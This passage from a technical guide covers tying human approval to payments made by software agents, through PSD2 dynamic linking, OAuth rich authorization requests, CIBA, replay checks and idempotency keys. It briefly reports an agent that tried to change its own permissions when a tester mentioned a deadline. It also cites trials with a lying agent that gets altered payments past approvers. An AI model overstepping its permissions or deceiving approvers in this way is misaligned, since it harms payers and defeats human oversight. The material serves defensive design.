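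When it generates, transmits and uses the code, the bank must also protect the amount, the payee and what the payer sees on the screen. Otherwise malware could show the clerk the supplier's account while the bank's system prepares a code for a criminal's account. The code would be valid and would match the payment to the criminal.

Article 9 covers phones and other devices that also run unrelated software. Banks must run the sensitive part in a separate secure environment and use mechanisms to ensure that nobody has altered the software or the device. An agent that can read the screen and press buttons on the clerk's phone poses a similar threat, so the firm should keep its agent off the device that produces the codes.

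Under Article 4, the bank accepts each code only once. It must be impossible to forge a code or derive a new one from earlier ones, and the bank must block further attempts after at most five consecutive failures.

### Two ways to compute the code

Suppose the clerk approves EUR 4,850.00 for invoice 1182 in the bank's phone app. The agent then adds the supplier's EUR 20 shipping surcharge, and the order that reaches the bank is for EUR 4,870.00. The app computed its code from this data, in canonical form:

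```
{"amount":485000,"currency":"EUR","nonce":"58c1","to":"AT870000000000003317"}
```

One way to compute the code is a keyed hash, for which the phone and the bank share a secret key:

1. The bank sends the payment data to the phone, which shows the amount and the account.
2. The clerk confirms with a fingerprint. The app computes HMAC(key, data) and shortens the result to six digits, say 604218.
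3. The bank repeats the calculation with the order it is about to execute. That order contains 487000 instead of 485000, so the result is different, say 913470, and the bank refuses the payment.

The other way is a device signature. The phone holds a private key that never leaves it, and the bank has only the matching public key. The phone hashes the data and signs the digest. The bank hashes the order it is about to execute and checks the signature against that digest. If the order contains 487000, the digest is different and the check fails.

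In both cases the bank has to take the data from the order itself. If it used a copy sent with the code, the agent could change the amount in the order and leave the copy unchanged. Without the nonce, two genuine payments of EUR 4,850.00 to the same supplier would have the same code, and the bank couldn't tell the second from a replay of the first.

The surcharge is within the firm's EUR 25 tolerance, but that makes no difference to the bank. The clerk has to see EUR 4,870.00 and confirm again.

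In *Length of authentication codes*, the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that answers questions about these rules, said that three digits could be enough. It pointed out, however, that three digits allow only 1,000 combinations and that an attacker gets up to five tries. This gives the attacker a 0.5% chance of guessing the code, compared with 0.0005% for six digits. The document also quotes a recital that accepts both one-time passwords and digital signatures.

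A person can type a six-digit code into another device. A signature is too long to type, so the phone has to send it to the bank directly. But a signature is better evidence in a dispute, because the bank has the same secret key as the phone and could have produced the six digits itself. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the signature with a shared-key code in their formal model, each approval still matched only one action and worked only once. The only guarantee they lost was that an outsider could verify who had approved.

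The code doesn't have to be calculated from the account number. Some hardware tokens accept only digits, but IBANs contain letters. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* therefore allows banks to include a meaningful part of the IBAN in the code, or none of it, as long as they meet the four requirements in some other way. For example, the bank can generate a random code, store it with the full order and send it to the clerk with the amount and account. The EBA's *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking* confirms that the phone doesn't have to compute the code. A bank that uses only part of the IBAN needs to check the rest separately, because if the code covered only the last four digits, about one account in 10,000 would match by chance.

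### When the final amount is unknown

The EBA's *Dynamic linking* distinguishes payments by whether the exact amount is known in advance. If it is, the final amount must be the same as the one the payer agreed to, so it can't be lower either. For example, if the supplier grants a 2% discount after the clerk has produced a code for EUR 4,850.00, the payment of EUR 4,753.00 needs a new code.

The firm should therefore finish its own checks before it involves the bank. Its payment service can look for a revised invoice, apply the tolerance and recheck the supplier's record, then request a code for the final amount. If the clerk produces that code, the bank's screen also gives the clerk a last chance to notice a mistake.

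Some card payments have no exact amount when the payer agrees, for example because a grocery shop still has to weigh the vegetables or a hotel doesn't know what a guest will take from the minibar. In such cases, PSD2 lets the bank block money on the payer's account only if the payer has agreed to the exact sum. The code is then specific to that sum, which works as a maximum.

Suppose an agent orders food for an office event, and the user agrees to a block of EUR 200.00:

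| Final amount | Result |
|---|---|
| EUR 192.40 | The payment can go ahead with the existing code |
| EUR 200.00 | The payment can go ahead with the existing code |
| EUR 205.00 | The bank asks for a new authentication or declines the payment |

According to the EBA, the same applies to card payments of unknown amount when the bank doesn't block any money.

The European Banking Federation, which had asked the question, argued that a small increase shouldn't require a second authentication. It said that a shop may pick the goods at 4 a.m., when the customer isn't there to approve the increase, and that authenticating again adds no security because the customer has already approved a genuine purchase. It also pointed to the customer's right to a refund if the final amount is more than they could reasonably have expected.

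The convenience argument is strong, but the security argument depends on the increase being genuine. A refund right helps only users who notice the overcharge, and users who have handed the shopping to an agent are less likely to read the bill. A maximum that includes a small margin solves most of the 4 a.m. problem without giving the shop an open-ended approval. The drawback is that the bank may hold more of the customer's money than the purchase costs.

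The Payments Association's *Let's talk about Strong Customer Authentication* describes a looser rule proposed by the British financial regulator, the FCA, that would allow increases of up to 20% over the approved price without further authentication. For a payment the size of invoice 1182, that would allow an increase of up to EUR 970, almost forty times the tolerance in the firm's own rule.

### Batches and split shipments

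Firms often pay many invoices in one batch, for which Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total amount and to the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code must cover every account number, given that a batch can contain thousands. The EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* says it must, and that changing, adding or deleting a single IBAN must invalidate the code. This is less work than it sounds, because a hash of the complete list has the same length however many payees the list contains.

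The wording leaves a gap, though. Suppose a batch pays EUR 4,850.00 to the supplier on invoice 1182 and EUR 1,150.00 to another supplier. If an agent swaps the two amounts after approval, the total is still EUR 6,000.00 and the payees are the same, so a code that covers only the total and the list of accounts would still be valid. The firm should hash each amount together with its account, and a tester can check this by swapping two amounts in an approved batch.

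Under the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, payers don't have to read the whole list of payees in a batch, as long as they can check it if they wish. Few clerks will scroll through 300 accounts, so the firm's own screen could put new payees and changed account numbers at the top.

Split shipments are harder to fit into the rules. Say an agent orders parts for EUR 900.00, and the shop sends EUR 600.00 worth now and the rest in two weeks, charging the card for each shipment. Article 5 doesn't mention this case, and neither does the EBA's answer on final amounts. The first charge is below the approved sum, but the bank is allowed to accept a code only once, so the second charge can't reuse it.

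The shop could charge the full EUR 900.00 at the start, but then the buyer pays for goods that haven't arrived. It could ask for a separate code for each shipment, which is safe but interrupts the buyer again. Or the bank could treat both charges as parts of one approved payment and track the remaining EUR 300.00. A firm whose agent orders from shops that ship in parts should ask its card provider which of these applies, and keep its own running total in any case.

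### Payments that need no code

The regulation also lists payments for which a bank may skip strong customer authentication. When a bank does so, no code links the payment to what the payer saw.

| Exemption | Condition | What stays unlinked |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | The payee is on a list the payer created | The amount and the number of payments |
| Recurring payments | Same amount and same payee as the first payment in the series | Whether the firm still owes the money |
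| Low value | At most EUR 30 each, and either at most EUR 100 in earlier payments or at most five of them since the last authentication | Amount and payee, within those limits |
| Low risk | The bank's fraud rate and the amount are below set thresholds, and a real-time analysis finds no warning signs | Amount and payee |
| Own accounts | Payer and payee are the same person or company, at the same bank | The amount |
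| Corporate processes | A payment process for businesses only, which the authorities consider at least as secure as PSD2 requires | Depends on the process |

A trusted payee list is a standing grant without a spending limit. Creating or changing the list requires authentication, so an agent can't add a criminal's account without the clerk. But once the supplier on invoice 1182 is on the list, the agent could send it EUR 48,500.00 and the bank wouldn't have to ask anyone to authenticate. The firm has to set the spending limit in its own payment service.

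The exemption for recurring payments applies only while the amount stays the same. If a bill rises by 2% a month, each rise changes the series and requires authentication.

The low-value limits apply to earlier payments, so a literal reading allows one more payment after the limit is reached. The total could then reach EUR 130 under the limit on the sum, or EUR 180 under the limit on the number of payments. An agent that makes many small purchases could pay this much to anyone before the bank asks for a code.

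For the low-risk exemption, the bank considers factors such as unusual spending, signs of malware and the location of payer and payee. It must stop using the exemption for any type of payment whose fraud rate is too high for two quarters in a row. A low risk score means that a payment looks normal for this customer, not that the customer approved it. A fraudulent supplier invoice for a typical amount may look entirely normal.

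The exemption for corporate processes is probably the most relevant one for a firm that pays suppliers through software. If the firm sends its payment files to the bank over a dedicated business channel, there may be no code for each payment, and the firm's own approval may be the only step where a person sees the amount and the account.

Banks may use these exemptions but don't have to, so an agent's payments can go through without a code for months before the bank requires one. Developers should test both cases, including what happens to an approved payment when the bank asks for a code and nobody is there to enter it.

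### What the code leaves out

Even when a code is required, it has to cover only two fields. Suppose the clerk has approved a EUR 4,850.00 order for machine parts, and something changes before the supplier receives it:

| Change after approval | Does the code have to become invalid? |
|---|---|
| The amount or the payee's account | Yes |
| The payment reference, from invoice 1182 to 1128 | No |
| The delivery address | No |
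| The goods, from new parts to used ones | No |
| The terms, from refundable to non-refundable | No |

A thief can change the delivery address without changing the payment, so the bank pays the right supplier the right sum and the parts go to the wrong warehouse. Banks couldn't check most order details even if the law required it, because they never see the order. The merchant has to check them, which is why AP2's mandates include a hash of the order the merchant signed. A firm that builds its own approval step should make it cover the complete payload and treat the bank's code as an additional check.

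Kodathala and colleagues also tested their payee-and-amount screen with an agent that described its actions truthfully and a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked a change. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with this short screen and 6% of the time with the full screen. The software bound every argument in both cases, so the difference came from the display.

The researchers attribute this to what the short screen hides in emails, which makes the result less worrying for ordinary payments. In their trials with a lying agent and an approver who compared the screen with the task, the short screen let through 1% of the attacks on banking tasks and 4% of those on travel tasks, while the full screen let through none. The 20% and 6% rest on assumed error rates, so they are weak evidence about real clerks. It is still plausible that the short screen lets more attacks through, because approvers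 can't object to a field they can't see.

### The next regulation and software agents

The EU is about to replace PSD2 with a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on December 14, 2026. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, banks must follow the PSD2 rules described above.

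Dynamic linking ties a payment code to an account number but doesn't establish whose account it is. Banks in the euro area must already offer to check the payee's name against the account for euro transfers, and the new regulation extends this to all credit transfers. If the fraudulent email about invoice 1182 had put a stranger's account into the payload, this check could reveal it. The payment service should treat a mismatch as a failed precondition and show it to the clerk, because an agent might dismiss the warning and continue.

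The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that phone makers will have to give payment providers fair access to the device features they need, which could make device signatures easier to build. Customers will also get a right to a refund when a fraudster poses as their own bank. That right wouldn't help the firm, because it covers only consumers and wouldn't apply to an email sent in the supplier's name.

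Neither article mentions a rule for payments started by software agents, but both are short summaries of a long law. Articles 4 and 5 of the current regulation refer only to the payer and have no separate rules for agents. If the agent prepares the payment and the clerk produces the code, the rules apply as they would without an agent.

Payment codes fit less well if the firm gives the agent the PIN and the signing key. The code would still match the amount and the payee, but no person would have seen either. Article 24 requires banks to ensure that only the customer is associated with these credentials, so a firm that shares them with an agent also works against its bank's obligations.

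A user who will be away might let an agent buy a printer for up to EUR 300 from any of five shops. At that moment there is no single payee or exact amount, so the bank can't produce a code specific to both. The user could return to approve the purchase once the shop and price are known, or the bank could apply an exemption. PSD2 requires authentication when the payer initiates an electronic payment, so the need for authentication may also depend on whether the bank treats the purchase as initiated by the user or by the shop. A firm should get its bank's position in writing before it lets an agent pay unattended, because that position determines whether anyone outside the firm checks the amount and the payee.

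## Carrying an approval in OAuth and CIBA

A bank's payment code covers the amount and the payee. OAuth, a standard that many web services use to let a program act for a person, can carry the rest of the approval to the service that executes the approved action. The program, called the client, requests permission from an authorization server. The server prompts the person and, if they agree, gives the client an access token. The client sends this token with each request to the service's API, the interface that other programs call.

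Traditionally, the client requests permission with a scope, a word such as `payments`. If the clerk grants that scope so that the agent can pay invoice 1182, the token allows payments of any amount to any account until it expires. The clerk may have read "EUR 4,850.00" on a screen, but the token doesn't contain that amount, so the bank can't compare it with the payment it receives.

### The invoice as authorization details

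To solve this, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396, define a parameter called `authorization_details`. It holds a list of JSON objects, and each object has a `type` that determines which other fields it may contain. For invoice 1182, it could look like this:

```
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
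  "locations": ["https://api.bank.example/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "4850.00"},
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "AT870000000000003317"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "invoice 1182",
  "frequency": "once"
}]
```

`locations` limits the token to one API, and `actions` lets the client make the payment and check its status. Both are among the five fields that RFC 9396 defines for use with any API. Most of the other fields in the request follow the RFC's payment example. `frequency` replaces the template line in the firm's payload. The bank can't read the firm's template file, so the payment service has to look up the setting and write it out.

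If an object lists several values in these shared fields, the permission covers every combination of them. A client that uses one object to ask to read and write contacts and photos can write to both, even if it only needed to write to one. Each invoice should therefore have its own object.

The authorization server must reject an object with an unknown type, an unknown or missing field, or an invalid value. If a request includes a `frequency` field that the bank's payment type doesn't define, the request fails, which is safer than dropping the field and asking the clerk to approve the rest.

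Each API's designers define their own types. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that RFC 9396 has no standard way to publish a description of a type. A firm with accounts at two banks may have to get a definition from each and write the same invoice in two ways.

The authorization server returns the granted details to the client along with the token. It must also make them available to the API, either inside a signed token or in reply to the API's query about the token. The granted details can differ from the requested ones. For example, the object above leaves out the firm's own account, so the bank could let the clerk choose one during approval and then add it to the details. The payment service should compare the returned details with its payload before it uses the token.

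### Asking the clerk on another device

OAuth usually sends the user's browser to the authorization server, but an agent that runs on a server may have no browser to send. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets the client contact the authorization server directly, and the server then asks the user on a phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give examples such as a customer who uses a phone to approve a payment at a shop's terminal. For the firm, it would work like this:

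1. The payment service proves its identity to the bank's authorization server and sends a request that identifies the clerk.
2. The server immediately returns a request identifier, `auth_req_id`, and the number of seconds until it expires.
3. The server notifies the clerk's phone, and the clerk approves or declines.
4. The payment service exchanges the request identifier for an access token. The identifier then stops working.

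The client can learn of the decision in three ways. In poll mode, it sends the server a request every five seconds, unless the server sets another interval. A 40-minute wait takes 480 requests at the default interval, though the server can reduce that number by holding each request open for up to 30 seconds. In ping mode, the server notifies the client when the decision is ready, and the client then collects the token. In push mode, the server sends the token itself to an address that the client registered. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a draft profile of CIBA for financial services, forbids push mode because it departs from the usual way of collecting tokens and may have unknown security problems.

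The client can use `requested_expiry` to ask for a time limit on the request, but the server doesn't have to grant it. According to Ping Identity's *PingFederate Server*, for example, the product accepts the client's value only if it is shorter than the server's own limit. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* gives a default of 300 seconds and a maximum of 72 hours. With the default, a request sent at 10:00 would expire at 10:05, long before the clerk leaves the meeting. The payment service could ask for 3,600 seconds, then check the server's reply for the actual limit. For any value above 300 seconds, Auth0 sends the clerk an email instead of a phone notification.

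This limit applies only to the request. The access token has its own expiry time, which starts to matter after the clerk approves.

RFC 9396 allows clients to send `authorization_details` in a CIBA request, but CIBA servers must ignore parameters they don't recognize. A server that doesn't support the details could therefore silently drop them, ask the clerk to approve the `payments` scope, and return a token that allows any payment. The payment service should stop if the details don't come back with the token. Developers can also test for support by sending a request with an invented type. A server that supports the details must refuse it, so if the clerk still gets an approval request, the server has ignored them.

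### What the clerk reads on the phone

CIBA has an optional `binding_message`, a short text that appears on both devices. A customer paying in a shop might see the code W4SCT on the terminal and check that their phone shows the same code. The matching code links the two devices but doesn't describe the payment.

Some developers use the binding message to describe the transaction anyway. In Auth0's sample request, it reads "Confirm payment of 2500", without a currency or a payee. A fuller description may not fit. Auth0 allows 64 characters and PingFederate 20, while Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* gives a limit of 8. The supplier's account number alone has 20 characters.

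A longer message would still be weak evidence of what the clerk approved, because the client writes it and the API never compares it with the payment. A compromised client could send the message "Invoice 1182, EUR 4850.00", request the `payments` scope, and use the token to send EUR 48,500.00 to a criminal.

The client also writes the authorization details, but the authorization server uses the same object for the clerk's screen and for the token. If the client asks for EUR 48,500.00, the clerk sees that amount, and if it asks for EUR 4,850.00, the token allows no more than that. The clerk still has to notice a wrong account number. The example above omits the payee's name, which the RFC's version includes, because a compromised client could put the supplier's name next to a criminal's account. The bank can show the account number with the result of its own name check.

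The server also has to be set up to show the details. Auth0's *Configure Rich Authorization Requests* includes a step for customizing the consent prompt to display them. If the prompt left out the account number, the clerk would not see it, even though the token contains it. Testers can put a distinctive value in every field and check that each one appears on the phone.

The binding message remains useful when the clerk can see both devices. The OpenID Foundation's draft describes a fraudster who starts a request for the same user at the same time as a genuine one. If the two requests look alike, the user can tell them apart only by comparing the messages. For invoice 1182, the firm's approval page could show a random code that also appears on the clerk's phone. If the agent works unattended, the clerk has no second screen to compare and has to rely on the details.

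### One token at the bank's API

Suppose the firm's bank supports both standards. At 10:00 the payment service sends this request, shown here without the encoding and the service's own credentials:

```
POST /bc-authorize

scope=openid
login_hint=finance-clerk-07
binding_message=W4SCT
requested_expiry=3600
authorization_details=[the object for invoice 1182]
```

The clerk sees the payment on the phone and approves it at 10:40. The payment service then collects a signed token with these contents:

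```
user:                   finance-clerk-07
audience:               the bank's payment API
expires:                10:45:00
transaction:            8b47-1182
authorization_details:  [the object for invoice 1182]
```

The payment service should recheck the supplier's record and the invoice before it uses the token. The bank can't do this because the token contains no information about the firm's records.

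The API first verifies the signature and confirms that the token is meant for it. It also needs to check that this person may pay from this account. The client chose whom to ask, and a compromised client might have named a colleague who approves everything. Then come three checks that tie the payment to the approval:

- The parameters match the authorization details.
- The token has not expired.
- Nobody has already used the approval to make a payment.

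The table shows what happens if the payment service sends four requests with the same token:

| Time | Request | Parameters match | Not expired | Not used | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40:10 | EUR 4,870.00 to the supplier | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| 10:40:20 | EUR 4,850.00 to the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| 10:40:50 | The same, after a lost reply | Yes | Yes | No | Don't pay again |
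| 10:50:00 | The same | Yes | No | No | Refuse |

For the first check, the bank has to decide what counts as a match, because RFC 9396 deliberately defines no standard way to compare two sets of details. The definition of the payment type should state whether `amount` is an exact sum or a maximum. The RFC also requires programs to compare text exactly, so the spaces in an account number matter again. The bank can avoid this problem by making the payment with the amount and account from the token.

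The check is only as precise as the details it uses. Auth0's example gives the payee's account as `xxxxxxxxxxx9876` and returns the same masked number with the token. An API with nothing else to compare could confirm only the last four digits. The token should contain the full account number, even if the screen masks it.

The second check is the simplest, because the expiry time is part of the token. A five-minute expiry limits the damage if somebody steals the token, but a payment can still go through twice in that time.

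Neither standard requires the third check. CIBA makes the request identifier single-use, so the payment service can't collect a second token with it, but neither CIBA nor RFC 9396 limits how often a client may use the token. A bank could follow both documents and still pay at 10:40:20 and again at 10:40:50, for a total of EUR 9,700.00. The token would be genuine and match the payment exactly both times.

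To prevent this, the bank has to keep its own record of used approvals. The record should block only a second payment, since the client may need the same token to check the status of the first. It should track the approval rather than individual tokens, because a client can sometimes get more than one token from the same approval. The sample response in RFC 9396, for example, includes a refresh token, which a client can exchange for new access tokens. If the bank recorded only the first access token's identifier, a new token would look unused. Auth0's documentation notes that a refresh token has no purpose when the user authorizes a single transaction, so the server shouldn't issue one here.

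The checks also fail if the API accepts another token for the same payment. RFC 9396 allows clients to use scopes and authorization details together so that existing applications can migrate gradually, but it recommends that each API use only one of them. If the bank still accepts the old `payments` scope, an agent holding a token with that scope can skip the approval.

This can happen without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an agent meant to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned a deadline, the agent tried to change the permissions directly. The article recommends never giving the agent a credential that allows the change, so that the application refuses the call whatever the agent's reason for making it.

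### Protecting the details on the way

Several additions to OAuth protect the approval in transit or the token after the bank issues it. None of them replaces the three checks.

With an ordinary OAuth request, `authorization_details` passes through the user's browser, where the user or malware could change it. A pushed authorization request prevents this by sending the data straight from the client to the authorization server, so the browser carries only a reference to it. CIBA requests already go directly to the server, so they don't need this step. The OpenID Foundation's draft requires CIBA requests to be signed, which lets the bank keep the signed request and show later which payment the firm's software asked for.

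A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key, so someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key. Curity's *What's Next for Open Banking* describes two ways to do this, one based on the client's certificate (mutual TLS) and a newer one called DPoP, which doesn't need a system for managing certificates. Neither stops the payment service from sending the same payment twice, because the service holds the key.

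Transaction tokens extend the binding inside an organization. At a bank, the API might pass a payment to a fraud check, which passes it to the ledger that moves the money. If one of these internal services is compromised, it could change the amount after the API has finished its checks. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose that the service at the entrance exchange the client's access token for a short-lived signed token, which then travels with the payment:

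```
transaction:  8b47-1182
scope:        supplier-payment
context:      EUR 4850.00 to AT870000000000003317
```

Each internal service verifies the signature and passes the token on unchanged. The ledger can then refuse an instruction to pay EUR 48,500.00, because the amount in the signed context is EUR 4,850.00.

The signature protects whatever context the bank put in, even if the clerk didn't approve it. The service that issues these tokens may build the context from parameters that the entrance service sends. The draft requires the issuing service to check that the new token's scope is no broader than the old one's, but a scope doesn't contain an amount. If the entrance service didn't compare the payment with the clerk's authorization details, a wrong amount would get a valid signature. The bank should make this comparison before it requests the transaction token.

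Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that their tokens don't resist replay, and they require lifetimes on the order of minutes or less and a unique identifier for every transaction. A service can store the identifiers it has seen and refuse repeats, but this is optional and may not be feasible if several copies of the service run without shared storage. A transaction token may also outlive the access token that the client presented. A bank that wants the 10:45 limit to apply to the ledger has to set that limit in its own policy.

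The draft has the consensus of the IETF's OAuth working group, which plans to submit it for approval in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft by an author at Amazon, adds the identity of the agent and of the person or system that started its work. This would help an auditor see that an agent made the payment, but it doesn't bind the approval to the amount or account.

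### Support in 2026

Auth0 documents the combination most directly. A client can send authorization details in a CIBA request, and the user sees them in an app or on a web page. In one use case, an AI agent asks a user to confirm the new time of a doctor's appointment. Auth0 requires a fresh answer to every CIBA request and doesn't check for earlier permissions, so an approval for one payment can't authorize a later one. The feature requires an enterprise plan or an add-on.

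Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* describes a similar product, built on CIBA and RFC 9396. The approval request can include tables, images and attachments, and the answer comes back with a "consent-integrity checksum". A buyer should find out which parts of the request this checksum covers. Both descriptions come from the vendors, so a buyer should also run the substitution and reuse tests before relying on either.

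The documents from banks and payment schemes cover parts of the combination:

| Source | What it describes | What is missing for invoice 1182 |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectID, Australia | A draft that uses CIBA with authorization details for card payments | Covers single card payments only, and identifies the merchant by name |
| Open Finance UAE | Payments that must match the consent the user gave | Says nothing there about an agent or about CIBA |
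| TBC Bank, Georgia | The bank's own CIBA service | The listed parameters for starting a request don't include authorization details |

The Australian draft, *ConnectID FAPI Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication Profile 1.0 Implementers' Draft 2* (Postnikov, 2026), comes closest. It requires authorization details for these card payments, including the amount, the currency and the merchant's name, but it doesn't mention agents and has no field for the payee's account. It also leaves open whether its default time limit of 300 seconds suits card payments.

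Open Finance UAE, the United Arab Emirates' scheme for payments through third-party apps, requires the app to send the payment with the same parameters the user authorized. For a single instant payment, the app must do so immediately after it learns of the approval. For batches, it has 15 seconds, after which the scheme's platform rejects the request. These time limits keep the gap after approval very short, but they don't address facts that changed while the user was deciding.

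TBC Bank's *The Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Authorization* lists a client identifier, a scope, claims and a hint about the user as the parameters for starting a request. A developer using this service for an agent's payments would have to ask the bank how it ties an approval to an amount and a payee.

The firm can use the combination without waiting for its bank if it runs or buys an authorization server and treats its own payment service as the API. The clerk approves invoice 1182 on a phone, and the payment service makes the three checks before it calls the bank in the usual way. The agent then needs neither the bank login nor access to the approval screen. OAuth is worth the extra work over running a stored payload when another organization has to verify the approval, or when the firm already uses an authorization server that can ask the clerk on a separate device.

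## Making one approval run once

Like a bank handling OAuth payments, the firm's own payment service needs a record of used approvals, but refusing every repeated request isn't enough. If the bank's reply to the order for invoice 1182 gets lost, the payment service may leave the supplier unpaid by giving up or pay twice by trying again. The nonce lets the payment service refuse a second use of the clerk's approval, and the idempotency key lets the bank answer a retry with the original result.

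### Marking an approval as used

The payment service stores the clerk's approval under a random identifier that it never reuses, such as `ap-7731`, which serves as the nonce. Simple code would read the approval's status, check that it is "approved", make the payment and set the status to "consumed". But if a message queue delivers the job twice, or an attacker sends two requests at once, two workers (copies of the program) can both read "approved" before either sets "consumed", and both will make the payment.

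| Time | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40:20.000 | Reads "approved" | |
| 10:40:20.003 | | Reads "approved" |
| 10:40:20.010 | Writes "consumed" | |
| 10:40:20.012 | | Writes "consumed" |
| 10:40:20.050 | Pays EUR 4,850.00 | Pays EUR 4,850.00 |

Reading and writing in separate steps leaves a TOCTOU gap of a few milliseconds. Writing "consumed" before paying, as the workers in the table do, doesn't close it. The service needs a compare-and-set command, like the one that protects the invoice's version number:

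```
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'consumed'
  WHERE id = 'ap-7731' AND status = 'approved';
```

The database lets only one worker change the row at a time. The first worker's command changes the row, and that worker continues. When the second worker's command runs, the status is already "consumed", so the command changes no rows and that worker stops. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that consumes its approvals in a single step like this.

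The payment service can put this command in the transaction that rechecks the supplier's record and adds the order to the table of outgoing payments. If the service crashes before the transaction commits, the database undoes everything and the approval remains usable. If it crashes afterwards, the order is already in the table and a separate program can send it to the bank.

In EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues claim an approval only after checks for expiry and changed records pass. They also map each approval to one execution right, however many times somebody presents it. Without that rule, presenting `ap-7731` twice could create two separate, unused rights.

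The record of consumed approvals should be kept in the payment service's database, where rolling back the agent's run can't undo it. In five of the audited runtimes, a rollback could undo the record. Restoring the database from an old backup would still erase any approvals recorded since that backup. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tests five frameworks that save and restore an agent's state. It treats it as a security failure when an external effect remains after a rollback but the restored agent has no record of it and may repeat it.

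### What an idempotency key does

The client, which here is the payment service, creates the key and usually sends it in an HTTP header:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Idempotency-Key: "8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324"
```

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) describes how servers should treat this header. It is an IETF working group draft, last revised in October 2026, and not yet a standard. Many payment companies already have their own version of the header. The table compares the draft with the rules for version 1 of the API from Stripe, a large payment company, as given in Stripe's *Idempotent requests*.

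| Question | IETF draft | Stripe, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the key? | The client, preferably as a random identifier | The client, as a random string or from something like a shopping cart's identifier |
| What does the server store? | The key and, optionally, a fingerprint of the payload | The status code and body of the first response, including errors with code 500 |
| For how long? | The server's owner decides and should publish the limit | At least 24 hours |
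| The first request has finished | A response consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended | The stored response |
| The first request is still running | Error 409 | Error 409; the client should wait and retry with the same key |
| Same key, different parameters | Error 422 | An error |

The October revision introduced the draft's wording on retries after the first request has finished, and the working group is still discussing it.

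An idempotency key makes a retry safe whatever went wrong the first time. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes three cases. If the first request never arrived, the key is new to the server, which processes the order normally. If the server failed partway through, it resumes the work, or starts over if its database rolled back the first attempt. If only the reply was lost, the server sends the stored result.

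If the first request returns error 500 because something broke inside Stripe, version 1 of the interface returns the same 500 to every retry with the same key for as long as Stripe keeps the key, even if the payment went through. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown and look up the payment itself. Version 2 retries failed work when it can and returns an updated response, and its idempotency window is 30 days.

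The time limit can also lead to a duplicate payment. If the payment service crashes on Friday at 16:00 with a request unanswered and restarts on Monday at 9:00, 65 hours have passed and Stripe may have deleted the key. A retry with either the old key or a new one could then make a second payment. Stripe advises developers to stop retrying 24 hours after the first request and find out what happened, and to contact its support staff before repeating a payment whose outcome they can't establish. Attaching the approval's identifier to the payment helps the firm match a later notification with its records.

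A server may also ignore the key. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will respect the header without knowing its rules. Header names also vary: PayPal uses `PayPal-Request-Id`, while the British open banking standard uses `x-idempotency-key`. If the client sends the key under the wrong name, a repeated order could run twice, and the mistake can go unnoticed because the first order still succeeds. Developers can check for this by sending the same order twice to the provider's test system. They should then reuse the key with a different account number, because the draft allows a fingerprint that covers only selected fields. If the fingerprint leaves out the account, the server could return the first payment's success message for an order it never carried out.

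### Why the key belongs to the approval

If the software creates a new key for each attempt, every retry looks like a new payment. The payment service should create the key once, when the clerk approves, and store it with the approval before it contacts the bank. It can store a random key or calculate one:

```
key = SHA-256({"approval":"ap-7731","tool":"create_payment","use":1})
```

The `use` number is for standing grants. A grant for 12 payments has 12 keys, and a retry of the third payment reuses the third key.

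According to Stripe, its libraries can create idempotency keys for automatic retries, but a developer whose program retries across separate calls or after a restart has to store the key and supply it each time.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured what happens when language models manage the keys themselves. Li, at Microsoft, simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment, and made requests fail in various ways, including timeouts where the request took effect later. When every service accepted keys, agents retried these timed-out requests 432 times with the original key, and none of the retries caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the agent had sent no key the first time, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both retries caused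 duplicates. Li recommends that the software around the model assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

Calculating the key from the payload alone causes the opposite error. If an employee should receive two travel advances of EUR 50 on the same day, with the same reference, the two orders have the same payload and so the same key. The bank returns the first payment's result for the second order, and the employee gets only EUR 50. The approvals have different identifiers, so calculating the keys from those gives each payment its own key.

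When an approval allows a tolerance, the payment service should fix the amount on the first attempt and leave any surcharge until it knows the outcome. Suppose the first order for EUR 4,850.00 times out, and the service rechecks the invoice before it retries. It finds the EUR 20 surcharge, which is within the tolerance, and sends EUR 4,870.00 with the same idempotency key. The bank rejects the order because its parameters have changed. If the service then retried with a new key and the first order had gone through, the supplier would receive EUR 9,720.00 in total.

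### When the agent asks for the payment again

The nonce and the key both assume that a repeated payment arrives with the same approval identifier. An agent that gets no reply may instead propose the payment afresh. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe a user who confirms one transfer of USD 500:

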